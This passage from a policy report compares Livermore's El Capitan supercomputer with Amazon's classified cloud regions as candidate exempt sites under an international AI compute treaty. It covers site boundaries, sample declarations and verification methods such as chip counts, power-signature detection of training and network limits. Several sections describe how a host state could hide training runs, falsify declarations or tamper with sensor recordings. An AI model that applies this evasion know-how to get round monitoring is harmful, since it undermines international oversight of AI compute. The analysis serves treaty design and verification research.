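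The same company also buys or designs the chips for both its commercial and classified data centers. A server meant for a commercial data center would probably work just as well in a classified one, and the clearest record of where it went would be the company's own inventory. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests requiring data centers and warehouses to hold chips for a minimum time before shipping them on, so that owners can't keep telling inspectors that the chips have just left. That would slow the movement of chips between sites, but the company would still keep the records for both.

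Software is just as hard to separate. A routine update that crosses the air gap could carry training code or a model's weights, and the people who approve it may have no duty to tell an inspector. An air gap also doesn't stop engineers with security clearances from carrying what they learn about training methods in either direction.

### Livermore's gateway and shared hub

Livermore's computers are in three zones, according to the laboratory's *Access Prerequisites*. Users can reach most of the open zone from the public internet. They can reach the restricted zone only through the laboratory's private network or an equivalent at another weapons laboratory, and the classified zone only through specific secure networks.

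A newer system called Wormhole lets people and programs outside the supercomputing network use software that runs inside it. It works roughly like this:

1. A user starts a program on one of Livermore's computers, such as a language model.
2. Wormhole gives the program a stable web address and can issue a token, a long password that other software can present.
3. Someone outside the network logs in, or an outside program sends a request with the token.
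4. Wormhole checks the identity, adds the credentials that the supercomputing network requires, and passes the request on.

*LC Wormhole* (Consolati, 2025) lists querying a language model from outside as one use, with tokens that last 45 days. A later LLNL bulletin mentions AI workflows among the automated clients that may use tokens. An AI agent elsewhere could therefore keep using a model at Livermore for weeks without a person logging in each time.

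Wormhole is less of an obstacle to fencing off classified computing than it sounds. Under the rollout plan that Consolati presented, it starts in the open zone and reaches the classified zone only at the last stage, and the bulletin still describes it as in early access. In the classified zone, it would presumably connect secret networks only to each other. Under the security section of *RFI Technical Considerations*, an air gap still separates classified and unclassified work.

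The main difficulty is Wormhole, which enlarges the area that must be fenced off. A diagram by Westlund shows it linking the supercomputers with the laboratory's office network, the machines that make and check parts, other nuclear weapons sites and cloud providers. If these links are made on the classified side, people at a factory in another state could run AI jobs on an exempt machine in California.

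NNSA's classified sites have had a common network for years. NNSA (2008) announced the Enterprise Secure Network to join all of them. The agency has now added the Enterprise Secure Network Hub, a central classified computing environment for collaborative weapons design, with Livermore as its primary data center (LLNL). A job notice from LLNL describes moving older functions of the network into this central environment. NNSA has also picked Sandia to build and run a classified cloud for email and collaboration, according to Sandia's *Information & Security Engineering*.

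The supercomputers have faster connections of their own. The three weapons laboratories share a classified link of 100 gigabits a second, according to *Remote Computing Enablement*, by Heer, Santos and colleagues. The laboratories also plan a storage system in which a file would appear at all three sites without anyone transferring it. At full speed, a one-terabyte model would cross the link in 80 seconds. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the outside connections of groups of chips to perhaps one megabit a second, to keep the groups from joining a large training run. At that speed, the same model would take about three months to transfer.

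El Capitan is therefore awkward to exempt by itself. It would be more natural to exempt the laboratories' whole classified network, and that exemption might also have to include NNSA's new cloud with Amazon.

Livermore may also lose its advantage on chip stock. In plans it sent to suppliers in June 2025, Livermore proposes to stop relying on one large machine from a single vendor. By about 2030, it would run its computing center as a single system, upgrading the parts for simulation, AI, data services, storage and networking separately and possibly buying them from different companies. Livermore describes this as converging with the technology of the largest cloud data centers.

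On each side of the air gap, Livermore would rely mainly on software to keep jobs apart and would not reserve any part of a system for one security level. This plan comes from a request for information, so Livermore may buy something different. If it follows the plan, its chips will start to arrive more the way a cloud company's do.

### The Pentagon's bridge to commercial clouds

The Defense Department has its own research supercomputers, separate from those at the weapons laboratories. In June 2026 the software company Parallel Works announced a contract to connect them with commercial clouds, including those of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Researchers use both through a single interface called ACTIVATE. The Naval Research Laboratory was the first major user and runs weather forecasts on it.

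The platform lets users "burst" from a government supercomputer to a cloud, renting extra capacity when they need it (insideHPC's *Parallel Works Unveils ACTIVATE Security Platform, Achieves DoD IL5 Provisional Authorization* (2025)). A training course from HPCMP, the Pentagon program that awarded the contract, covers moving data between supercomputers and the cloud, spreading work over several supercomputers and setting up private AI models.

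The contract is weak evidence about classified sites. ACTIVATE is approved only up to Impact Level 5, the highest unclassified level, and the department offers it as a shared service on NIPRNet, its unclassified network (Parallel Works). Nothing in the announcement involves the weapons laboratories.

Jobs that run on more than one computer are a reason against defining an exemption by who owns the computer. If an agreement exempted every military supercomputer but monitored commercial clouds, a job could start on an exempt machine and finish on a monitored one, and inspectors at the cloud would see only part of the work.

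### A judgment on each boundary

The laboratory machine is easier to fence off today, mainly because few chips cross its boundary. The advantage is modest and could disappear around 2030.

The cloud region's buildings are easier to fence off, as long as its AI chips have buildings to themselves. Livermore could make its site as easy to fence off by moving Tuolumne elsewhere. The small secure rooms that CoreWeave and Leidos plan to fill with AI chips would probably be harder to fence off than either, because there could be many of them inside buildings with other uses.

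A laboratory's chip stock is clearly easier to fence off than a cloud company's. A cloud company could narrow the gap by ordering chips for its classified regions separately and letting inspectors record the serial numbers before delivery. It would also have to stop borrowing spare parts from its public cloud, which would cost money and delay repairs.

The two kinds of site are about equally easy to fence off at the network boundary. Both can keep out the public internet, but both also serve distant users over secret networks that inspectors can't see. Cloud regions probably receive more routine software from outside, while the laboratories have very fast links to each other. For either kind of site, negotiators would do better to fence off the whole secret network than one machine or building on it.

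The laboratory also has the clearer boundary in legal ownership, but this boundary matters least. Scher and Thiergart point out that companies could keep owning their chips under an agreement that gathered them in a few monitored places. A government could also require a cloud company to move its classified regions into a separate subsidiary with its own staff and accounts. That would make it harder to move chips quietly, though the parent company would still have engineers who know how to train a frontier model.

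## Which is easier to declare?

Government supercomputers are easier to declare than classified cloud regions, because the US government has already published most of what a declaration of El Capitan would contain. Amazon has published the names of its classified regions but little about what is inside each one.

A useful declaration of an exempt site would list its location, chips (ideally with serial numbers), power supply, operator, purpose, and any changes since the last declaration. The stated purpose could be as brief as "nuclear weapons work", since an exemption is meant to spare the owner from explaining further. Changes need more detail, because a site's equipment and use can shift within months, as Venado's did.

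### Two sample declarations

The table fills in a declaration for El Capitan and another for Top Secret-East, Amazon's oldest classified region, from public sources alone.

| Item | El Capitan | Amazon's Top Secret-East |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Second floor of Building 453, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, California | Eastern United States, judging by the name. Blank: addresses, number of buildings |
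| Chip type | AMD MI300A | Nvidia chips and Amazon's Trainium, offered across its government regions. Blank: which models are here |
| Chip number | 44,544 to 46,080, depending on the source. Blank: serial numbers | Blank |
| Power | 36 megawatts at peak | Blank |
| Operator | Lawrence Livermore National Security, for NNSA | Amazon Web Services |
| Purpose | Mainly simulating nuclear weapons. Blank: share of time spent on AI | Top Secret government work. Blank: which agencies, and how much each uses |
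| Changes | Up to three cabinets added since 2024. Blank: planned upgrades | Amazon planned to start building new government capacity in 2026. Blank: this region's share |

The Pleasanton Weekly, a local newspaper whose reporter visited El Capitan while it was being tested, gives the machine's location. LLNL gives the highest chip count, 46,080 in 90 cabinets, on a public page for the machine's users. Another LLNL page, *Reference Systems*, gives 44,544. At 512 chips per cabinet, the two figures match 90 and 87 cabinets, so the lower one may be out of date.

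TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) allows a rough check of the two counts. It lists El Capitan with 11.34 million cores. Each MI300A chip has 24 ordinary processor cores and 228 GPU compute units, so if the ranking counts both, El Capitan ran the speed test on about 45,000 chips, too many for the lower count to be current. The two counts differ by 1,536 chips, so even this well-documented machine would need an official figure.

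The entries for Top Secret-East are blank where Amazon's announcement about government computing gave no information. The missing facts may not all be secret, since land records, building permits and contract notices could supply some of them. The announcement also omits contract values. Its figure of up to $50 billion is Amazon's planned spending, which may differ greatly from what agencies have agreed to pay.

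### Why the laboratories' machines are already public

The government has reasons to advertise its weapons supercomputers. Simulations have replaced test explosions, so a rival impressed by the computers has more reason to believe that the warheads work. When NNSA finished upgrading Livermore's computing center, a program manager called the new capability "evidence of the country's commitment to leadership in high performance computing" (NNSA 2022). Intelligence agencies have much less to gain from such publicity.

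Speed rankings also show power use. Dividing El Capitan's speed by its listed efficiency gives a power draw of about 30 megawatts during the test. But entering the ranking is voluntary. China's listed machines fell from 63 to 46 between two editions, according to TOP500's *El Capitan Retains Top Spot*, and Xinhua counted only 18 in November 2026, against 163 American ones. China's LineShine, which draws 42 megawatts, first appeared on the list in June, in first place. TOP500 (2026) notes that no other big Chinese system was reported in November, but that is poor evidence that none exists. Cloud companies can enter too, and Microsoft's Eagle, part of its Azure cloud, was seventh in June.

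Budget requests to Congress cover machines that are still being installed. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* (2026) appears to request about $233 million for Livermore's part of Advanced Simulation and Computing, the program that pays for El Capitan. The department also names the weapons supercomputers in operation, reports that it is deploying and testing Mission, and even describes a smaller program that adapts weapons computing to help intelligence agencies assess foreign nuclear weapons.

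In the same request, the government discloses less about the "dedicated AI compute capability" for NNSA's offices, at whatever classification levels they need. The request gives no chip type, number or location. If this equipment goes into ordinary server rooms, it could be as poorly documented as the classified cloud.

Environmental reviews often give the earliest notice, because federal agencies have to study the effects of major construction. ExchangeMonitor's *Exascale Computing Site Upgrades at Livermore Clear Final Environmental Hurdle* (2018) reports that the upgrade for El Capitan had passed its last environmental review by January 2018. The machine began classified production work more than seven years later. At Los Alamos, the Department of Energy has published a decision that allows "an additional supercomputing complex". The laboratory also plans a 14-mile power line, which is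 disputed locally because it would cross the Caja del Rio Plateau (ExchangeMonitor, 2026).

A company building on private land needs local permits but usually no federal review of this kind. This difference may narrow because the government is making its own reviews less open. Strzemp (2026) reports that NNSA will not publish a draft of its site-wide review for Sandia's New Mexico laboratory, which removes a chance for the public to comment.

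### What each fact would give away

An address helps a rival aim missiles, plan sabotage or put listening equipment nearby. Declaring El Capitan's address would do the United States almost no harm, since a local newspaper has already printed the building number. The address of a Top Secret cloud building is more sensitive, although a rival's intelligence service may well know it already.

Details of the power supply can be just as useful to an attacker. LLNL has published a list of the equipment next to Building 453, including a 115-kilovolt line, transformers and cooling towers. An attacker could stop the computers by damaging that equipment without touching the building. A declaration could give the total megawatts and leave out how the power arrives.

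If hackers and spies learn which type of chip a site uses, they can work out which hardware to study for flaws and which shipments to tamper with. This risk is similar at both kinds of site, and smaller if the site uses common chips that a rival would study anyway.

The number of chips is much more sensitive for intelligence work than for weapons work. Rivals already know what the weapons laboratories do, and a chip count reveals very little about how a warhead is built. But rivals could use an intelligence agency's chip count to estimate how much material the agency can process. On the assumptions used earlier for Venado, one H100-equivalent running a large model can write roughly 1,000 long answers a day, so a region that declared 100,000 of them could summarize about 100 million documents or phone calls a day. A rival that learned this might encrypt more of its traffic, and if the number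 doubled in a year, it might suspect that the agency had found a new source of data.

Construction spending reveals a site's scale almost as well as a chip count does. Amazon's plan comes to about $38 million per megawatt, so disclosing $1 billion in construction spending would suggest around 26 megawatts, or 26,000 H100-equivalents. A service contract's ceiling is less revealing, because agencies may not spend up to it and may buy things other than AI computing.

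The division of chips among agencies is probably the most sensitive fact and the least useful to the other parties, who mainly need to know how much computing is exempt. The United States publishes its total intelligence budget each year but keeps most of the breakdown secret. It could do the same for computing by declaring one total for each cloud region or for all regions together.

Frequent updates would also reveal sudden increases in the number of chips, for example before a military operation. Yearly updates would hide these increases, but would also allow chips to be added or removed without being reported for months. Keeping the declarations confidential would protect the sites from terrorists and from states outside the agreement. It would not protect the sites from China if China were a party, because China would receive the declarations.

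### Could rivals catch a false or missing declaration?

Satellites are good at finding large data centers but show little of what is inside, so they can expose a site that a state left off its list more easily than a false entry on the list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise treats finding hidden data centers as a separate task from accounting for the use of known ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten concluded in July 2026 that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Their cooling equipment makes these sites recognizable. That many chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters, but they need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. A 1-megawatt site can use air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket, and a 100-kilowatt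 site fits in a 12-meter container.

The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single public analysis, in which a program searched satellite images for data centers. The program found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed four smaller ones, the largest of which was 3.2 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if a state actively hides its data centers, nobody can rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

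Tracing AI chips to their owners works better than looking for the buildings that hold them. Public research has located sites holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 3 million, partly because it looked only for large sites. Researchers have traced 15.7 million chips to an owning company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the remaining 4.5 million could also be traced, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, still more than 20 times as many as El Capitan has.

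A large cloud region would be easy to find, since even a sixth of Amazon's planned capacity would draw more than 200 megawatts. But from above, a classified building may look like any other Amazon data center, and tracing its chips would lead only to Amazon. Suppose the United States declared three classified buildings and left out a fourth. China could see all four but might struggle to prove that the fourth was used for classified work. The omission would be riskier under an agreement that also monitored large commercial data centers, because the fourth building would have to be declared as either classified or commercial.

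Small secure data centers, such as those CoreWeave and Leidos plan, are the hardest to detect. A room of 1,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 1 megawatt, well below the limit for satellite detection. At 40% utilization, it could do enough computation to reach the Scher draft's ban threshold in 29 days. Rivals would have to rely on purchase records and informers, and a small site has fewer employees who might inform.

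Livermore could not hide its supercomputer hall, which has 85 megawatts for computing and about 15 more for cooling, according to a Livermore official in the Exascale Computing Project's *Siting the El Capitan Exascale Supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*. A false count of the chips inside would be harder to catch, because El Capitan, Tuolumne and RZAdams together draw 40 megawatts at their peak, leaving enough power for another machine larger than El Capitan. Smaller computers use some of the remaining power and some is probably spare, but a rival could not confirm that from the size of the power supply.

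Satellites can miss smaller government machines too. At one kilowatt per chip, Venado's accelerators would need only about 2.6 megawatts. If Los Alamos had put Venado in a separate building and never announced it, satellites might have missed it.

### Checking a company's records

A cloud company's declaration could be easier to cross-check than a government's, because more outsiders keep records of what the company buys and builds. Nvidia knows how many chips it sold to Amazon. Builders, electric utilities and local planning offices know about the data centers, and auditors check the company's accounts. If Amazon understated its chip count, those records could reveal the discrepancy. A government, however, can pay for equipment from a secret budget and forbid everyone involved to discuss it.

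This argument is reasonable, but it also applies to the laboratories, which buy their machines from companies. HPE and AMD have records of what they supplied for El Capitan. Amazon's Trainium chips are a partial exception because Amazon designs them itself, so no outside chip designer has records of selling them. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and that only three make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. These manufacturers' records could also provide a check on Trainium.

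The greater difficulty is that purchase records show Amazon's total and not the classified share. Inspectors could find that share by subtraction if they also monitored Amazon's commercial data centers. For example, if Amazon had bought 2 million H100-equivalents and inspectors counted 1.87 million at commercial sites, the declared classified total should be 130,000. But a 2% error in the purchase figure would change the result by 40,000, nearly as many as El Capitan has. Serial numbers would make the subtraction more precise, because each chip could appear on only one list. For a laboratory machine, inspectors could compare the declared count directly with the seller's delivery records.

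Other parties would also ask whether Washington could dictate what the record keepers report. It has considerable power over Amazon, Nvidia, HPE and AMD, which are all American. Records from TSMC in Taiwan, or from the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, would be more independent, although Taiwan and South Korea both depend heavily on American military support.

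## Which can inspectors check without learning secrets?

Inspectors could probably confirm the size of either kind of site without learning much that the United States needs to hide. Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. In a classified cloud region, network limits and company records could give a partial answer. At a weapons laboratory, most methods of finding out would either expose weapons data or stop the machine from doing its main job.

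An inspector checking a cap of 30,000 chips needs to know how many chips came in and how many left. Ruling out a forbidden training run requires evidence of what the chips did for most of the year, and that evidence tends to reveal the host's permitted work too.

### Six layers of checking

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sorts the main methods into six layers, each of which could in principle check a whole agreement by itself:

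- security features inside AI chips, which allow attestation (a signed report of what a chip is or what it ran)
- network taps, which log the data passing between chips
- analog sensors, such as power meters, which measure chips from outside
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work, such as recruiting informants and intercepting communications

The first three layers need substantial research before they could withstand a determined government. The other three could start fairly soon, but nobody knows how reliable they would be. All six are meant to detect large violations, in which thousands of chips run for months.

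Scher and Thiergart give rough feasibility ratings and development times for individual methods. The last two columns of the table show how each method applies to the two kinds of site.

| Method | Question it answers | Feasibility and development time | Weapons laboratory | Classified cloud region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying and counting chips | Size | High, under 1 year | Easy before classified work starts | Constant work, because chips keep arriving |
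| Watching the perimeter and gates | Size | High, under 2 years | Practical | Practical if AI chips have their own buildings |
| Limiting links between groups of chips | Use | High, under 1 year | Would cripple large simulations | Allows agencies to run finished text models |
| Comparing power use with recorded examples | Use | High, under 2 years | Recording could expose weapons work | Needs the agencies' consent |
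| Accounting for all chip time | Use | Medium, under 1 year | Leaves a large gap for simulations | Possible if agencies cooperate |
| Rerunning a sample of declared work | Use | Medium, 1 to 5 years | Exposes Restricted Data | Exposes agencies' data and companies' models |
| Secure processors attached to chips | Both | Medium, 2 to 5 years | Hard to approve on a classified machine | Hard to approve, with several owners to persuade |

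These times assume strong political will, so they should probably count from the day governments decide to pay for the work.

Scher and Thiergart also point out that access can make up for immature technology. An inspector who may read the code, for example, doesn't need an advanced sensor. Most proposals rely on that kind of access. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors and only three include rerunning declared work. But a state asks for an exemption because it doesn't want to give inspectors that access.

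### Counting chips and measuring power

Inspectors could record each chip's type and serial number at the loading dock, before the chip holds any secrets. When the chip leaves, the host may prefer to destroy it, and inspectors could watch.

Cameras could cover the time between inspections. Scher and Thiergart propose aiming them at the chips, which would help keep the staff and their screens out of view. The recordings could be stored in tamper-evident cases for inspectors to review on site, as the IAEA does with its own cameras, so the cameras wouldn't need to send live pictures abroad.

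Livermore has let the technology site ServeTheHome film El Capitan, so the cabinets' appearance is presumably not sensitive. Amazon might worry more about revealing its cooling systems and the design of its Trainium servers.

Power meters provide a separate check on the chip count. Wasil and colleagues expect a facility's total energy use to give a reasonable estimate of how much computing it did, but they warn that this coarse measure may catch only large violations. An inspector checking a cap needs only occasional readings, which protects the host because a detailed record of power use could show when an agency was unusually busy.

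### Perimeter monitoring at a 30-megawatt hall

Suppose the United States declares an exempt hall with 30,000 H100-equivalents and 30 megawatts of power, about what El Capitan draws. The two figures agree at Koopmanschap and Barten's rate of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. Monitoring could work like this:

1. Before classified work starts, inspectors record every chip's type and serial number and check the building for hidden rooms.
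2. They put sealed meters on every power line into the hall, including the lines from backup generators.
3. The host starts classified work, and the inspectors stay outside from then on.
4. Guards from both sides watch the gates, and inspectors record every chip that enters or leaves.
5. Each month the inspectors learn from the meters whether the hall stayed under 30 megawatts.

If the hall drew 36 megawatts, the extra power could run about 6,000 more chips, and the host would have to explain it. A draw of 24 megawatts would be consistent with an honest host whose hall was less busy than usual.

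At El Capitan's 0.77 kilowatts per chip, however, 30 megawatts could supply 39,000 chips. The gate records would narrow the range and reveal upgrades. If the host replaced 3,000 chips with newer ones that each did 2.5 times as much work, the number of chips would stay the same, but the hall would gain 4,500 H100-equivalents.

Even if every check succeeded, the hall could still do a great deal of forbidden work. The Scher draft's ban threshold is 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which the hall could perform in 23 hours at the 40% utilization assumed earlier. It could perform 10<sup>26</sup> in about 96 days. Perimeter monitoring limits how much computing the hall could do, but gives no evidence of how the hall was actually used.

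A low enough cap would make that evidence unnecessary. On the same assumptions, about 8,000 H100-equivalents can perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year, so a smaller site could not finish a run of that size in that time. Venado would fit easily under such a cap, but El Capitan is more than five times the limit.

### Telling a weapons simulation from AI training

Inspectors can't tell from chip counts or total power use whether a computer is running a weapons simulation or training AI, because both jobs can keep the same chips busy for weeks.

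*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests checking whether an organization's claimed use of its computing is plausible. An AI company that claimed to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulation would look suspicious, while a weapons laboratory that claimed to be simulating weapons would not.

Inspectors can learn more from the pattern of a site's power use than from the total. When thousands of chips train a model together, they repeatedly compute and then pause to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Because the chips all peak together, training leaves about 3% of a site's power capacity unused, while running finished models leaves about 21%, according to a study that *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites.

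*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows this cycle even when its speed drifts. It caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window. At that rate, a site running no AI training would set off about three false alarms a day, so the researchers also combined many windows to judge a whole run. The best disguise they tried escaped detection in 13% of day-long runs, but it needed 93% more computing to reach the same result in a small training experiment.

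These numbers are encouraging, but they come from simulated data centers. The method also needs at least two power readings a second, which would reveal much more about a site than the monthly result in the 30-megawatt example.

The bigger problem for a weapons laboratory is that the detector responds to any regular cycle of the right speed. Kimpson and colleagues warn that software unrelated to AI can trigger it. A weapons simulation could plausibly cause false alarms because its chips exchange results with their neighbors after each time step.

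Scientists at Livermore train neural networks on simulation results as part of their normal work, so inspectors would need to know how large each training run was, not just whether training had occurred.

Sensors attached to individual chips do better. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their software sorted the recordings into training, running finished models and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

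Inspectors might therefore be able, in principle, to tell weapons simulation from training, but they would need physical access to the hardware and probably a permanent presence on site. Researchers have also used signals of this kind to recover the design and weights of neural networks, so a weapons laboratory would have to assume that a foreign government's probe could reveal something about its simulations too.

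*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs no examples of cheating. Inspectors record a chip's current while it does permitted work, and later treat anything that looks different as suspicious. On one H200, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training. It also caught all 188 episodes hidden in permitted work during a test day, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

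That is an excellent result for one chip running a very small model. At the same false-alarm rate, a hall of 30,000 chips would produce more than 3,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine the readings.

The method also depends on a complete and honest recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the alarm was on almost the whole time the chip was idle. That failure is obvious, but if the operator has tampered with the recording, the method can miss training without any warning. Inspectors could catch some failures by running a known training job and checking that the alarm goes off.

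An inspector would normally check that a recording is genuine by reading the code while the chip runs it, as Scher and Thiergart propose. US law on Restricted Data would probably prevent that for a weapons simulation. Livermore could instead offer recordings of unclassified simulations on Tuolumne, which has the same chips as El Capitan. The Trilateral Initiative's experts similarly had to test their instruments on unclassified objects. If the recordings from Tuolumne and El Capitan did not match, inspectors would have to decide whether the mismatch came from cheating or from the difference between the two codes.

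### Accounting for chip time

An operator could also try to show that permitted work used nearly all the available chip time. Inspectors would add up the hours each chip was available, subtract the hours of permitted work they had verified, and check that the remainder was too small for a forbidden run.

The 30,000-chip hall has about 263 million chip-hours a year. At 40% utilization, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, so the operator would have to account for at least 74% of the year's chip-hours to rule one out. To rule out a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, it would have to account for more than 99.7%.

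A laboratory would struggle to meet even the easier target. If half of its chip time went to simulations that inspectors couldn't verify, that time would be enough for almost two runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

Inspectors could verify part of a year's work by rerunning a random sample of it. For AI training, the operator would keep the data, the settings and saved copies of the model from different stages. The inspectors would pick some short segments of the training, repeat them on a separate computer, and check that each produced nearly the same model as the operator's saved copy.

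This separate computer would have to satisfy both the inspectors and the host. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the inspectors supply and guard the machines while the host controls everything that leaves the room. The inspectors might learn only whether each segment matched.

The same paper suggests designing a similar test for work other than AI, or moving that work to chips that are poor at AI. A weapons laboratory would find both difficult. Rerunning a simulation would mean loading warhead data onto a computer that a foreign government supplied. Moving simulations to ordinary processors, like those in Livermore's Lynx cluster, would defeat most of the purpose of buying El Capitan.

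In a cloud region, the secrets belong to more parties. An intelligence agency would have to let its data into the shared computer, and OpenAI or Google might have to let in its model's weights. If one agency refused, there would be a gap in what inspectors could check, but the others could still take part.

Rerunning work also makes power readings more useful. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone limit hidden computing only weakly, because an operation's energy use varies with the type of number and where the data is stored. If inspectors could also rerun declared work under known conditions, the most computing that could stay hidden fell to about 6% of the machine's capacity in the best case.

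The researchers measured Nvidia A100s, which are older chips. If the 6% applied to the 30,000-chip hall, up to 5.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations a year could go unnoticed. The check would then be reassuring under a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but useless under the Scher draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>.

### Limiting and recording network traffic

Network limits restrict what the chips can do, so inspectors don't have to identify each job. Under the limits Scher and Thiergart suggest, a group of, say, 128 chips could still run a trained language model, because questions and answers are short. However, the group couldn't usefully join others in a large training run. Inspectors would check the cables and watch them with cameras, without seeing any code.

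Limiting connection speed is the best available method for a classified cloud region whose customers mostly run finished text models. Slow connections would be a greater burden for an agency that analyzes video or satellite images. Better methods for training over slow connections could also make the limit less effective.

A group of 128 H100-equivalents would take about 62 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations on its own, but about seven and a half months to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. So network limits, like the accounting method, work much better under a high threshold.

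At Livermore, the same limits would prevent the work the exemption was meant to protect. A large simulation runs on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. If inspectors slowed the connections between those chips, El Capitan could run only small, separate jobs.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes recording the traffic between a site and the outside world. A device on each cable would compute a hash of the data, a short code that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal its content. Inspectors would keep only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Inspectors could later choose hashes at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching data in a secure facility for testing.

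If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but so far the device is only a design.

The device is meant to stop an operator from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work. It helps less at an exempt site, because the military could train and use a model there, with few results leaving the site. The later tests would also require the host to put classified traffic into a facility that other countries trust.

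### Signed reports from the chips

Attestation could answer both questions if everyone trusted the chips. A chip would sign a statement that it had run a particular program on particular data, and inspectors would receive the signed statement without the data. Part of the technology already exists, and the UK AI Security Institute has worked with Anthropic and OpenMined on a pilot that used security features in chips to test AI systems confidentially.

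These features are not yet secure enough to stop a government. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the technology. A flaw in the chip itself usually can't be repaired after manufacture.

Other governments would also worry because American companies design the chips. Amazon's Trainium chips, for example, would be signing reports about Amazon's own data centers. The weapons laboratories, in turn, would distrust security software that foreign experts had helped design.

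Some chips could also prove their location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay shows roughly how far the chip is from each server. That wouldn't work on an air-gapped machine, which can't receive the signals.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

People can reveal a violation that no sensor was designed to detect. Large AI projects also involve many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends sending many employees on short, regular visits to an office that the inspectors control, so that a whistleblower doesn't stand out. Both sides would agree on the questions in advance to keep the conversation away from unrelated secrets.

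Whistleblowers can receive large rewards where the law allows them. Wasil and colleagues describe three who received $83 million for revealing that Merrill Lynch, an American investment firm, had misused customers' money. But an employee with a security clearance at Livermore or Amazon could go to prison for giving classified information to a foreign inspector.

The United States would have to change its law to let employees answer a few specific questions, such as "Has this site trained a general-purpose language model above the limit?" Even then, an employee might fear for their clearance and career, and most staff know only their own part of the work. The government could also restrict a forbidden project to a small, loyal group, which could shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering.

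National intelligence agencies don't need the host's permission to watch exempt sites, and they would do so whatever the agreement said. Smaller countries would have to rely on the intelligence that larger ones chose to share.

### Could the supplier act as a witness?

A cloud region has a second record keeper, the company that runs it, which a government-run supercomputer largely lacks. Amazon needs to know how many chips it has and how long each customer uses them so that it can send bills and plan purchases. Livermore logs the jobs on El Capitan, but it is the organization under inspection, and HPE, which built the machine, presumably knows little about its daily use.

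Those records could reveal a large training run even if Amazon couldn't read the customer's data. At the rate used earlier, 10<sup>26</sup> operations would occupy 20,000 chips for nearly five months. Few customers would use that many chips continuously, so inspectors could ask about any account that did.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that an agreement could require cloud providers or host governments to report violations, since they should notice them before an international inspector does. If a provider reported a customer, suspicion would fall on the customer, but if it stayed silent and inspectors later found the violation, the provider would share the blame. This might work well for commercial customers, but in a classified region the customer is the host government, so the only parties required to report would be the suspected government and its contractor.

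Amazon would not be an independent witness, because the company and its cleared staff are bound by American secrecy law. The agencies' usage figures may be classified, and Amazon would then need the government's permission to share them. Amazon also needs government customers to pay for the data centers it plans to build for them. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how much a supplier can lose by resisting the government, although that dispute was about how the military could use a model.

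Amazon has some reason to be honest, because it sells cloud computing all over the world and foreign customers might leave if they learned that it had helped the US government cheat. But that is a weak safeguard if the government orders the company to keep quiet.

A model supplier would know even less about a forbidden training run. OpenAI receives no usage data from Venado, and even under its agreement with the Defense Department it can supervise only its own models. An agency could train a different model on the same chips without OpenAI's knowledge.

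Suppliers would be more useful for reporting what enters an exempt site. OpenAI could declare each model it delivers, and inspectors could examine that model in the monitored data center where OpenAI trained it. HPE, AMD and Nvidia could declare the chips they deliver. The government would have to agree to disclose the deliveries, as it did when OpenAI took o3 to Los Alamos. These declarations would not cover open-weight models, because no supplier delivers them.

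Inspectors should therefore treat Amazon's usage records as a more detailed version of the American declaration and compare them with other evidence. If Amazon reported that customers had used 40% of a region's chip time, but power meters showed the region running near full power all month, someone would have to explain the difference. To make a false declaration convincing, the government would need the bills, meter readings and gate records to agree, which would require more people to know about the deception.

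## Which is likelier to grow?

Both will almost certainly grow, but classified commercial clouds will probably add much more AI computing by 2030 than the weapons laboratories will. Amazon's planned government computing is about 15 times the size of Livermore's whole supercomputer hall, measured in megawatts. But Amazon hasn't disclosed how much of the new capacity will be classified, which makes the forecast less certain.

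### What Amazon has committed

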